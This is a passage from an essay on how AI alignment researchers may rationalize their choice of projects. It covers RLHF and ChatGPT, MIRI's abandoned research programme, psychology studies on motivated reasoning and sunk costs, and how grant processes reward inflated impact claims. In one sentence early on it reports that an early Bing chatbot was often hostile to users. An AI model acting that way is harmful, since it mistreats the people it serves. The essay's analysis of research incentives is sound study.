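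Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation group METR, thought this result probably exaggerated the advantage, since the small model had been trained to please that kind of judge. When a commenter pressed him, Ngo accepted that the true figure might be much lower, but he maintained that Christiano should have discussed the result even if Christiano no longer believed it. Ngo and Habryka also cited the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was often hostile to users and apparently hadn't been trained with RLHF. Another commenter blamed Microsoft for training it badly and pointed out that other models trained without RLHF didn't share some of its faults.

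Ngo's broader objection is that the next step never really happened. Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike, another leading alignment researcher, had all justified RLHF as preparation for better ways of supervising AI. In Ngo's account, the engineering that followed was hard to distinguish from the work of someone trying only to make AI more capable.

Ngo tells a similar story about WebGPT, the browsing project that Schulman had presented as a way to make models more honest. A researcher who was on the team around then described ChatGPT to him as WebGPT without the web, because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the training from human feedback. Ngo thinks ChatGPT also reused much of WebGPT's code. If so, work that alignment researchers had joined for its effect on honesty contributed directly to the product that set off the race. This account rests largely on Ngo's memory and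 what he heard from colleagues. WebGPT's effects also don't show whether the hope for more honest models was sincere.

Some evidence favours the researchers. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, nearly two years before ChatGPT made the company famous. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, later went to the same small theoretical group. A commenter argued that these departures are surprising if the two had mainly wanted to be near something important. Ngo replied that people gain less from an AI company after a few years there, so their leaving did not conflict much with his view. He may be right, but his theory is hard to refute if it treats joining such a company as evidence of bad motives while giving little weight to leaving.

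Ngo said that different evidence did move him slightly towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. The evidence was that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and one of Christiano's main critics, had at the time praised a paper from the RLHF work because it measured how the method breaks down when developers push it too hard.

Habryka mentioned that some of the earlier arguments took place online, so someone could check the old comments to see whether advocates of RLHF changed their account of what would have happened without them. We would learn more about the reasons they gave from this than from another round of estimates, but we wouldn't learn which of those reasons had persuaded them to do the work.

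### MIRI gives up on its own research programme

MIRI changed its plans more radically than either Christiano or the DeepMind team. In 2017 it began a research programme to find foundations for AI that people could understand and direct, without relying on the methods behind today's language models. From 2018 it kept most of its results private because it worried that they might help others build dangerous systems. Ngo cites this secrecy as an example of giving up prestige for a stated goal.

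In its annual update in December 2020, MIRI announced that the programme had largely failed. Nate Soares, then its executive director, said that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He wasn't sure whether it had failed because of how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the problem, or the theory of change. He did not defend the programme as worthwhile for training people or making the subject respectable, although he could easily have done so.

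MIRI didn't have a replacement ready. In January 2024 it published a new strategy that put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to stop the development of AI more capable than people. They said public discussion after ChatGPT had given them some hope that this was possible. MIRI's agent foundations team left the organisation later that year.

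MIRI moved from a direct route to an indirect one after the direct one failed, which is when one would expect an excuse. But it changed what it did as well as its reason for doing it, so this wasn't a shifting justification. The three-year gap between announcing the failure and announcing the new plan also counts in its favour, because an organisation that only wanted to protect its reputation would probably have announced both together.

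A sceptic could still find the new view convenient, because if alignment is too hard for anyone to solve in time, MIRI can't be blamed for failing to solve it. But Yudkowsky had been saying for many years that the problem was extremely hard, so he didn't invent the idea to explain the failure. Because so much of the research was private, outsiders can't judge how much the failure should have taught anyone. They have to take MIRI's word that the programme was promising and that it went badly.

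The admission also covered only one programme. Ngo includes Yudkowsky in a list of influential people who have not published a thorough account of what they got right and wrong, and MIRI's influence on the field went well beyond its own research. Changing its mind meant that MIRI gave up the work it was best known for and took a position that put it at odds with the AI companies, but campaigning also brought it far more public attention than its technical papers had.

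The table compares the three cases. It treats Christiano's as a defence of old reasons, since he did not say that they had changed.

| Test | DeepMind team on sparse autoencoders | Christiano on RLHF | MIRI on its 2017 programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated record of the old reason | Goals on record in 2024, but predictions published only with the results | Writings from 2015–2017 support the main reason; what advocates said later is disputed | Aims on record in 2018, but most of the research was private |
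| Admission of failure | Yes, including wasted effort in 2024 | Stands by the work, but admits misjudging when the next methods would succeed | Yes, for this programme only |
| Evidence before the change | Yes, and outsiders can repeat the experiments | No change claimed; critics think ChatGPT should have prompted one | Yes by its own account, but outsiders cannot check the research |
| Work changed | Largely, though Google DeepMind still released new autoencoders | Moved to theory in 2021, before the dispute | Yes, over about three years |
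| Cost borne | Devalued much of a year's work, but kept the team and its skills in use | Left a leading company; critics give this little weight | Gave up its best-known work, but gained public attention |

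## Motivated reasoning and sunk costs in judging one's own research

In psychology, motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a wish to reach some conclusion affects how a person looks for evidence and judges it. Because it feels like ordinary reasoning, researchers who stand by their old work, as Christiano did, can't easily tell whether they are right about it or have reasoned their way to the answer they wanted.

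Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the experiments and proposed that people who want a conclusion search their memory for beliefs that support it, and may combine these into new arguments. They accept the conclusion if they find a justification that they think would persuade a neutral observer. They don't notice that they would have remembered different facts if they had wanted the opposite conclusion. But they can believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". In one experiment, students who heard that introverts do better academically rated themselves as less extraverted than other students did, but most were extraverts and still described themselves that way.

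People also judge unwelcome evidence more harshly. Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men who consumed a lot didn't share these doubts, which suggests that the women weren't doubtful just because heavy consumers know more reasons to think caffeine is safe. In another experiment, people with a reason to dislike a study rated its methods as less sound, although they still recognised which parts were stronger.

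### Vague and distant benefits

Most people think they are above average in many ways. Kunda cites experiments by David Dunning and colleagues, who found that this belief is more common for ambiguous traits such as sensitivity, which people can define to suit themselves. The effect shrank when the experimenters gave people a specific definition. "My project helps the field" is also ambiguous, so a researcher can define "help" as whatever her project provides.

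A distant benefit should also be easier to believe in, because no result will contradict it soon. This is an inference from Kunda's mechanism, and the experiments she reviewed did not test how people judge the long-term benefits of research.

Having to justify a judgement to others can reduce bias if people know about it before they see the evidence. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda describes, people who were warned in advance relied less on their first impressions, but telling people after they had seen the evidence made no difference. Hanna didn't have to explain her project's benefits until she had worked on it for eight months. If Tetlock's result applies to research, the grant form came too late to help her judge that project, though it might help her think about the next one.

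Some of the research that Kunda relied on has not held up well. In a classic experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion and then move towards the view they defended. The usual explanation is that they want to justify having freely chosen to write the essay, so people given no choice should change less. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this in 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 people. Writing the essay shifted opinions compared with writing on a neutral subject, but having a choice made no significant difference. So a researcher who writes a grant application may come to believe its arguments, but not necessarily because she needs to justify her choice of project.

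The idea that choosing something makes people like it more has better support. This is difficult to test, because people tend to choose what they already slightly prefer. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, a meta-analysis of 43 studies with 2,191 participants, included only experiments that corrected for this and still concluded that choices change preferences.

### Giving the wrong reasons for a choice

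A researcher might also be wrong about why she chose her project. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often explain a choice using general ideas about what would plausibly cause such a choice, without observing the real cause. Their explanation will be right if the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

In one study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it had not. A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found that position mattered.

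In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which were meant to influence later answers. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make people think of the detergent Tide. The pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers, and said things like "My mother uses Tide" instead. When asked directly, about a third thought the pairs had probably influenced them.

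Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, but said their own predictions were no better than their participants'. Another possible explanation for the stocking study is that shoppers look at items from left to right and wait until the end before choosing. They could then be right that they were comparing quality, and miss only the effect of the order. These studies show that people can be wrong about their reasons, but not how often this happens with important decisions that took months.

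### Defending a choice they did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University reported an effect they called choice blindness. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% including those they identified afterwards.

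Independent raters found that people explained the switched choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. About 13% of the explanations for switched choices mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. But about 11% mentioned a feature that only the chosen face had, so some people were still giving their original reason.

In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010) extended the result by switching samples of jam and tea that shoppers had chosen. The shoppers noticed at most a third of the switches. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) extended it to moral questions, using a paper survey that secretly reversed some of people's answers. Many people then accepted the reversed answers as their own.

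More recent studies suggest that people often notice a switch and say nothing. In the first experiment of *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the program switched eight of their choices. They mentioned 56% of the switches at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants correctly picked out 83% of the switches they hadn't mentioned. Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others had thought the switches were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened when they saw a switched picture, whether or not they mentioned the switch.

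The second experiment used black-and-white faces, as in the original study, and gave a less clear result. The 23 participants mentioned 60% of the switches, but later identified only 29% of those they hadn't mentioned. Some may have missed the switches, or noticed them and then forgotten which faces were involved. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete et al., 2025) found that people were more likely to point out a switch when the experimenter seemed unreliable, so their silence depends partly on whether they trust the experimenter.

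Researchers have found that people can quickly invent a convincing reason for a choice, even one they know they didn't make. An alignment researcher is unlikely to forget which agenda she chose, but she may still invent a reason for choosing it. If Hanna fluently explains why she studied arithmetic in a small model, her fluency is poor evidence that she is giving her original reason.

### Sunk costs

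A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and can't recover. It is a fallacy for people to continue with something just because of what they have already put into it. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more resources into a course of action that is going badly.

In 1976, Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company with two divisions. Some students chose which division would get $10 million for research and development, while others read that someone else had chosen. They all then learned whether that division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups, whose division had done well or been chosen by someone else, gave it between about $8 million and $9.5 million on average.

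In a study published in 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer randomly charged 60 people buying season tickets at a university theatre either the full price or a lower one. Those who paid full price went to about 4.1 of the first five plays, compared with 3.3 for the others, but the difference disappeared in the second half of the season. In another study published that year, they asked 48 people to imagine running an aircraft company that had nearly finished developing a plane when a rival started selling a better one. Of these, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the budget on finishing it. When the question mentioned no earlier spending, only 10 of 60 people said they would spend the same amount on such a plane.

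Later studies have found the effect, but it is often small. Many Labs, a replication project led by Richard Klein (2014), tested a version of it on more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. People who imagined having paid for a football ticket were about 0.3 standard deviations more willing to go to the game in freezing weather than people who imagined the ticket was free. In a computer game where people searched for treasure on islands, Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2007) found only a small and erratic tendency to stay longer on islands that had cost more to reach.

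The sunk cost in research is mostly time rather than money, and the evidence is mixed on whether time already spent affects people's decisions. In experiments by Dilip Soman (2001), people mostly ignored it. But David Ronayne and colleagues (2021) found that 23% of people who had worked to earn a lottery ticket refused to exchange it for one that was clearly better. Ronayne and colleagues attributed about a third of this effect to people valuing things more because they own them.

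### When it makes sense to continue

Past work can leave a researcher with skills, tools or a half-finished result, and these are good reasons to continue if they make future work more productive. Say Hanna expects two useful results a year from her current agenda and three from a different one. She would need five months to learn the new methods and would produce nothing during that time. Her best choice depends on how long she plans to keep working.

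| Time left | Results if she stays | Results if she switches |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 1.75 |
| 15 months | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 36 months | 6 | 7.75 |

The table doesn't include the eight months Hanna has already spent. They matter only because they taught her the methods of her current agenda. One way to check for the sunk cost fallacy is to imagine that someone with the same skills took over the project yesterday. If that person should switch, so should Hanna.

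Hanna is unlikely to say that she is staying because of those eight months. Arkes and Blumer found that people who had already invested in a project also rated its chance of success higher than people who hadn't. Hanna could similarly raise her estimate for the current agenda by counting the training of students as one more useful result each year. She would then expect nine results from staying over 36 months, and staying would seem the better choice in the table. But students would also learn from the other agenda, so she should add their training to both columns or to neither. A researcher can easily make this mistake with indirect benefits, because she has spent much more time thinking about what her own project offers.

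### How well researchers judge their own papers

The best evidence on AI researchers comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked authors how likely each of their submissions to the 2021 conference was to be accepted. They told the authors that the conference had accepted about 21% of papers in the previous four years. They received 9,907 answers.

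The median predicted chance of acceptance was 70%, but the conference accepted only 25.8% of papers. Predictions of up to 35% were fairly accurate. Above that, papers with higher predictions were no more likely to be accepted, and more than 5% of answers expressed complete certainty.

Only 26.7% of those asked gave a prediction, but their papers were not rejected unusually often, since 27% of the predictions were for papers that were accepted. Some authors may have exaggerated in case a reviewer saw their answers, although the organisers had promised to keep them private. When two separate committees judged the same papers, they disagreed about 23% of them, but this noise doesn't excuse the overconfidence, because it gave authors good reason to avoid extreme predictions.

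Authors with several submissions also ranked them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, it rejected the one the author thought better 34% of the time. Co-authors disagreed about which of two joint papers was better in 32% of cases. Only 12.3% of those asked said whether reading the reviews had changed their opinion of their paper. Among those who answered about a paper that was later rejected, more than 30% thought more highly of it than before. That could be motivated reasoning, but a reviewer may also have pointed out a strength that the author had missed.

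Authors seem to be better at comparing their own papers than at judging how good they are overall. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) used 1,342 researchers' rankings of their own submissions to ICML 2023, another large conference. Over 16 months, authors' top-ranked papers received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as their lowest-ranked ones. Among accepted papers, authors' rankings also predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors may attract more citations to their favourite papers by promoting them more, but the result held after Su and colleagues adjusted for self-citations and for how early each paper appeared online.

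These findings are compatible, because someone who gives two papers a 90% and a 60% chance can rank them correctly and still be far too confident about both. Asking an alignment researcher which of her projects is most useful may therefore be more informative than asking how useful each one is. Even her ranking might be poor, though, because she gets far less feedback on usefulness than authors get on acceptance and citations.

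### Whether expertise or intelligence helps

Reviewing experience somewhat improved the NeurIPS authors' predictions, but not enough to make them good. Rastogi and colleagues scored each prediction by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection). Lower scores are better, and predicting 25% for every paper would score about 0.19 if the conference accepted a quarter of them. Authors invited to review scored 0.36, and those invited to oversee reviewers scored 0.33, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did better than authors invited to do neither.

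Researchers can also be biased when they judge other people's work. In 1977, Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper with the same methods but different results. Reviewers rated the methods more highly when the results agreed with their own theoretical views. Few reviewers saw each version, but the finding fits Yale law professor Dan Kahan's comment in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to motivated reasoning.

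Kahan and colleagues also reported that being good with numbers can make political bias worse. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of results that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When it was about gun control, they did much better if the correct answer suited their politics, so the gap between the two political sides was widest among them. People often cited the study to argue that clever people are better at fooling themselves. But Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample representative of the United States.

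The results for sunk costs are more encouraging but inconsistent. Arkes and Blumer found that students who had taken economics courses were just as susceptible as others. In the lottery experiment by Ronayne and colleagues, people who scored better on a test of whether they question intuitive answers were less susceptible. None of this gives alignment researchers good reason to assume that their intelligence or training makes them either less or more susceptible.

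### A study that would test alignment researchers

None of these studies measured alignment researchers' reasons for choosing an agenda. Most of the participants were students or shoppers making small decisions, and the conference authors were predicting whether their papers would be accepted, not how much impact they would have. The experiments make it plausible that sincere researchers rationalize, but they don't show how many do.

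A more direct study would recruit researchers who are about to choose a project and who mention an indirect benefit, such as informing regulators. Each would privately list the projects they were considering and estimate the benefits of each. They would all read the same accurate report on how often regulators use this kind of research, but half of them, picked at random, would read it before choosing a project and the other half a month after starting work.

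If the benefit guides their choices, a discouraging report should lead more of the early readers to pick a different project. If commitment biases their judgement, the late readers should find the same report less convincing than the early readers do. A year later, the experimenters could ask everyone why they chose their project and compare the answers with the private lists.

Suppose that 15% of researchers would drop their favourite project without reading the report, and that reading it first would raise this to 30%. The study would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is several times the number of full-time researchers in pragmatic interpretability, so the study would have to recruit from many agendas.

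## How grants, hiring and promotion reward inflated impact claims

A funder who can't check impact claims still has to choose between applicants, and the obvious way is to back the projects with the highest stated impact. Grants would therefore tend to go to projects whose impact somebody had overestimated, even if researchers' wishes never affected their judgement.

Suppose two researchers apply for one grant. The first has a project worth 5 on some scale and describes it as worth 9. The second has a project worth 6 and describes it accurately. The funder chooses the first and gets 5 instead of 6. A funder who knows that applicants exaggerate might halve every claim, but would then compare 4.5 with 3 and make the same choice. Discounting everyone equally corrects the funder's expectations without changing who gets the money. If the second researcher learns of the discount, it also gives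 her a reason to exaggerate, because she has to claim 12 for the funder to value her project at 6.

### Selection among honest applicants

The first researcher may sincerely believe her project is worth 9. Suppose 20 researchers estimate the impact of their own projects, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The project with the highest estimate is probably better than average, but its researcher probably also overestimated it. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

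If the true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of s, the highest of 20 estimates is again 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on average. The winning claim is then on average 1.87 × √(1 + s²) above the value of the average project, but that project's true value is only 1.87 / √(1 + s²) above it.

| Size of typical error (s) | Winner's claim | Winner's true value | Overestimate |
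|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.09 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 4.18 | 0.84 | 3.34 |

When errors in applicants' impact estimates are as large as the real differences between projects, the winning project's claimed lead over the average project is twice its real lead, even if applicants don't overestimate their impact on average.

Indirect benefits are usually harder to estimate than direct ones, which gives claims about them an advantage in this contest. Suppose ten of the applicants claim direct benefits with s = 0.5 and the other ten indirect benefits with s = 2, while the true values have the same distribution in both groups. The highest claim will come from the second group about 89% of the time. A funder could prevent this by discounting the vaguer claims more heavily, but would need to know how reliable each kind of estimate is.

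Some people are also optimistic about everything they do. If the errors vary by person rather than by project, and a funder supports the top fifth of a large pool with s = 1, the successful applicants will be about one standard deviation more optimistic than the average applicant. They are also the most likely to stay in the field, train students and review the next round of proposals, so their level of optimism may come to seem normal.

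### Impact statements in Britain and Australia

Britain's research councils introduced a requirement called Pathways to Impact in 2009. Applicants wrote a two-page plan for bringing about change outside academia and a summary of up to 4,000 characters on who would benefit, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. Australia's research council also asked for a short impact statement.

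Chubb and Watermeyer's *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (2017) examined what 50 academics in the two countries thought of these statements. According to The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, the academics worked at two research-intensive universities, in fields from the arts to the physical sciences, and included both writers and reviewers of impact statements. Many thought exaggeration was almost unavoidable if a project had no obvious use. One British professor said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies."

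The pressure came from employers as well as funders. In *Impact sensationalism* (2016), Chubb and Watermeyer quote an Australian professor who thought any academic who had never embellished a grant application would be in trouble with his head of department. British policy let applicants say they saw no route to impact, but they had to justify this fully, and the councils expected it to be rare.

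Most of these academics weren't rationalizing, because they knew they were exaggerating. An Australian lecturer came closer to rationalizing by denying that the statements were lies and describing them as imaginative stories about how research might fit a bigger picture. Someone who sees the statements this way can more easily come to believe them.

The interviews show that some academics exaggerate, but not how many. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, replied that only a small number of proposals went too far and that expert reviewers could tell which claims were plausible. Some of the academics said that impact wasn't a deciding factor when they assessed grants, and others said it was. But applicants have a reason to exaggerate as long as they believe the impact statement might matter.

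### Why Britain dropped the separate statement

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees the research councils, decided in December 2019 to abolish the separate impact sections. Research Professional News' *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact* described the decision as part of a drive to reduce bureaucracy. The memo, quoted in an introduction to *Coherence Front to Back Key to Usable Impact Statements* by Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela (2020), said the requirement had helped change research culture, but that in most cases the information did not "enable us to make better funding decisions".

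The UK government gave a different reason, calling it unnecessary to make researchers precisely forecast the long-term benefits of unpredictable projects. A commentator in *The Government wants to make applications easier*, published by Research Professional News, did not recognise this as a description of the old requirement. From March 2020, UKRI still required applicants to cover impact, but in their main case for support and with no extra pages, as Laegran explained in *UKRI: Impact is core to the research application process*.

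Impact statements won't help a funder choose between applicants if they are all similarly impressive and nobody can check them. They also won't help if reviewers care more about the science, and the memo doesn't blame exaggeration. The University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean* says that applicants often left the statement until the end, and that people thought it didn't really count. A plan written after the project was designed can't have guided the design, even if the plan is entirely true.

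### Promotional words in grant applications

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, studied 901,717 abstracts of successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. They identified 139 adjectives that applicants used as hype and whose frequency changed between 1985 and 2020. They counted an adjective as hype if a writer could delete it or replace it with a neutral word without losing information. Over the period, 130 of these adjectives became more common, and the share of abstracts with at least one of them rose from 72% to 97%.

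"Important" and "major" were among the few words that became less common, while "critical" and "key" became much more common. This is consistent with applicants needing stronger words to stand out once everyone calls their work important. However, the coders judged each word by how applicants used it in 2020, so they may have missed hype that had gone out of fashion. Many of the words also describe a project's novelty or staff rather than its impact.

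NIH may have encouraged the growing use of promotional adjectives in grant applications. In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (2022), Millar, Batalo and Budgell searched 16,495 of its funding announcements for the same adjectives and found that they had become 41% more common since 1992. For 55 of the words, including "impactful" and "transformative", the trend in announcements matched the trend in applications. This doesn't show that one trend caused the other, and the study didn't compare individual announcements with the applications they attracted.

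Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023) found in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* that the same words also became more common in 2,394,480 journal abstracts from NIH-funded research. They suggest that researchers reuse wording from their applications. An exaggeration written to win a grant could therefore outlast the grant and reach readers who don't know where it came from.

*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compared successful grant applications with unsuccessful ones, because successful ones alone can't show whether hype helps. The largest sample was 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish private funder. In the median proposal, one word in every hundred was on a list of 139 promotional words. As the share of these words increased, the estimated chance of funding rose from 11% to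 21%, after adjustments for the applicant's publications, citations, earlier grants and other factors. A smaller sample of 3,210 proposals to two American public funders, all from one university, gave a similar result.

Peng and colleagues suggest that applicants may use promotional words because they have something new to offer. Proposals with more of these words also scored higher on innovativeness, measured by how unusual their combination of references was. But that score had no significant association with funding, so a preference for innovation among reviewers doesn't easily explain why proposals with more promotional words seemed to do better. The words might still reflect some other merit that reviewers noticed, and the study doesn't establish that adding them to a proposal would improve its chances.

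### What AI safety funders ask

Alignment funders also ask about impact, though often more briefly. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million on technical work. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest. The funder listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites, and described the risks that motivated the list. It told applicants that "we may ask you to connect your proposal to these motivations".

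This is useful both to someone who reads about the risks and then picks a project that addresses one, and to someone like Hanna, who has already done the work and needs to give it a purpose, so the two could submit the same paragraph. Coefficient Giving's separate call on AI governance excludes work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI", so an applicant whose work has a modest benefit has to make it sound larger or apply elsewhere.

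Some application forms go further. The Meta charity funding circle, a group of donors that doesn't specialise in alignment, asks for "reasons this grant is one of the most impactful opportunities". An applicant who thinks her project is good but not among the best can't answer this honestly. Since few projects can be among the best, most of the answers will be false.

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) states its priorities as scientific questions, such as which measurements best predict how a model will misbehave after release. It accepts other proposals if they clearly advance the scientific objective of the relevant section. Reviewers can judge whether a proposal does this more easily than they can judge its effect on the risk of catastrophe. But *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, an advertisement for the same funding on an effective altruism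 website, lists its "routes to impact" as direct impact, building skills and career capital, and networking. The advertisement therefore gives researchers two indirect benefits to cite before they have thought of a project.

At the Long-Term Future Fund, one investigator assesses each application's possible benefits, drawbacks and cost, and gives it a score. Assessing drawbacks matters in alignment because a project can do harm by speeding up AI. The fund is part of EA Funds, whose *Get funding for your high-impact project* says that people can apply for up to $500,000 in less than an hour. This makes it easy to apply, but the applicant's own account of the impact is likely to be brief, and the assessment depends heavily on the investigator.

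### A grant for how someone works

A funder can also support a researcher without expecting the research to have much impact. In 2019, Habryka explained why he had recommended an LTFF grant to Alex Turner, who was working on ways to measure an AI system's side effects so that developers could limit them. Habryka thought the work was very unlikely to lead to much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. He asked readers to see the grant as an endorsement of "the higher-level process" Turner was using, not of the research direction.

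Habryka gave this indirect reason when he recommended the grant, so it wasn't post hoc, and he said openly that he doubted the direct benefit. Funding of this kind gives a researcher less reason to exaggerate, because she doesn't have to persuade the funder that her current project will work. Turner responded by asking publicly for the best reasons to be pessimistic about his research. He listed several of his own, including that even a full solution might not help with other parts of alignment, and said he didn't intend to argue back.

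Habryka also consulted other alignment researchers who were excited about the work. He said he would probably not have recommended the grant without their support, or at least not such a large one, because he would have worried about drawing attention away from better approaches. Judging how someone thinks is also harder than reading an application, so funding based on such judgments may favour people whom grantmakers already know.

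### Credit, hiring and promotion

Funders and employers mostly reward what they can see, and from outside, a group that withholds a dangerous idea looks the same as a group that never had one. Kulveit, whose group in Prague kept some promising ideas for improving language models to itself, wrote under *What just happened?* that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He thought that if the group had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer or more famous.

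Kulveit also thinks these rewards gradually shift people's beliefs about what is harmful, until the rewarding choice seems acceptable or even helpful. In his view, few people decide to do harm for money, and intelligence only gives people better arguments for what they are rewarded for doing. Another commenter, who thought he could earn ten times as much by making AI more capable, said he wanted to avoid being killed by AI much more than he wanted the money. Kulveit accepted that some people can think this way, and said he knew perhaps tens of them, but he would rather improve the incentives than depend on sacrifice. Ngo was more interested in a few leaders behaving very well, because this would make it easier for others to follow.

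The public evidence about hiring at AI companies is mostly personal recollection. Ngo says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also recalls strongly downvoting a forum post because he feared the alignment community would alienate the company. Impact claims can also help a company recruit, as they did for WebGPT.

Incentives haven't always favored such claims. When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, two of its teams stood out for taking AGI seriously, and he says this made it hard for both to recruit. Claiming to prepare for AGI seems to have put many researchers off at the time. Recollections like these don't show how companies decide on promotions, or whether safety staff who make larger claims about their work are promoted faster.

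### The case for asking about impact

Funders still have good reasons to ask about impact. In the model with 20 honest applicants, choosing the highest claim gives a project that is 1.32 standard deviations better than average if s = 1, and 0.84 better if s = 2. Choosing at random gives an average project. Asking how a project would lead to impact can also reveal that an applicant has never thought about who might use the results.

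Grantmakers can also assess impact themselves instead of relying on the applicant's answer. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement in which trainees from MATS, a programme for new AI safety researchers, work with staff at the funder Coefficient Giving. The trainees assess how important, neglected and tractable a possible project is, and interview outside experts. A funder that chooses its research areas this way can compare applicants within an area mainly on whether they can do the work. Since those applicants share roughly the same route to impact, they gain little by exaggerating it.

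Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela suggest judging an impact statement by how far it commits the researchers to producing something usable. They would look, for example, for a project that starts from a question users have asked or needs users' help to collect data. If Hanna had let people who write testing standards choose which skills she studied, a reviewer could have seen that their needs had shaped her experiments. Unlike merely stating a benefit, this commitment would have changed her project, perhaps into one she found less interesting.

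Track records also limit exaggeration, because most researchers need more than one grant. A 2024 test page on Manifund, a website for funding projects, seems to reproduce questions from an EA Funds form. The questions cover applicants' previous successes and failures and, if a project builds on an earlier EA Funds grant, how that grant went.

Rejecting applicants who have been caught exaggerating deters others only if the funder catches enough of them. Suppose an honest applicant has a 20% chance of a grant in each round, and exaggerating once raises this to 30%. If the funder catches her, it rejects her in the next five rounds, so she loses one grant on average. Exaggerating gains her 0.1 grants and loses her 0.3 × p, where p is the chance that the funder catches an exaggeration it has funded. She therefore comes out ahead unless the funder catches at least a third of such cases. A funder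 can realistically do this when applicants promise to release a tool within a year, but not when they claim that students will shape the field in 15 years, because most applicants will have received their last grant from that funder long before anyone can check.

### How grantmakers' own predictions turn out

Grantmakers can be overoptimistic too, and a few have checked whether they are. Open Philanthropy's staff often write down the probability of events connected with a grant, such as the recipient reaching a certain goal by a certain date. In 2022 Javier Prieto reported on 743 of these predictions whose outcomes were known. They were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events given a 60% chance, for example, happened about 60% of the time. But predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true less often than that confidence implied.

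The staff's predictions had an average squared error of about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The NeurIPS authors did worse on the same measure, although the questions were too different for a fair comparison. The staff's probabilities roughly matched how often the predicted events happened, but they were only modestly higher for events that happened than for those that didn't. The predictions covered all of the organisation's work, not just AI safety, and a grant can meet every goal without making a catastrophe less likely.

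In 2021 Nuño Sempere, an outside researcher, reviewed the outcomes of 23 grants that LTFF made in 2018 and 2019. He judged that about half had done as well as expected or better, but he found too little information to judge about a quarter. LTFF's own scores are hard to use as forecasts because, according to one of its managers, scores from different periods aren't directly comparable.

Both exercises covered only funded projects. To learn whether exaggerated claims are helping weaker projects win grants over better ones, a funder would also have to follow the applicants it rejected. It could record a forecast for every application, fund a few at random from those just above and below its threshold, and compare the results several years later. That would test its judgement only on close decisions, and only for benefits that appear within those years.

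## Switched outcomes and spin in medicine and social science

Few alignment researchers have left a dated record of what a project was for. Before a trial starts, medical researchers usually have to write down what they will measure, so auditors have been able to compare many of these plans with the papers that followed.

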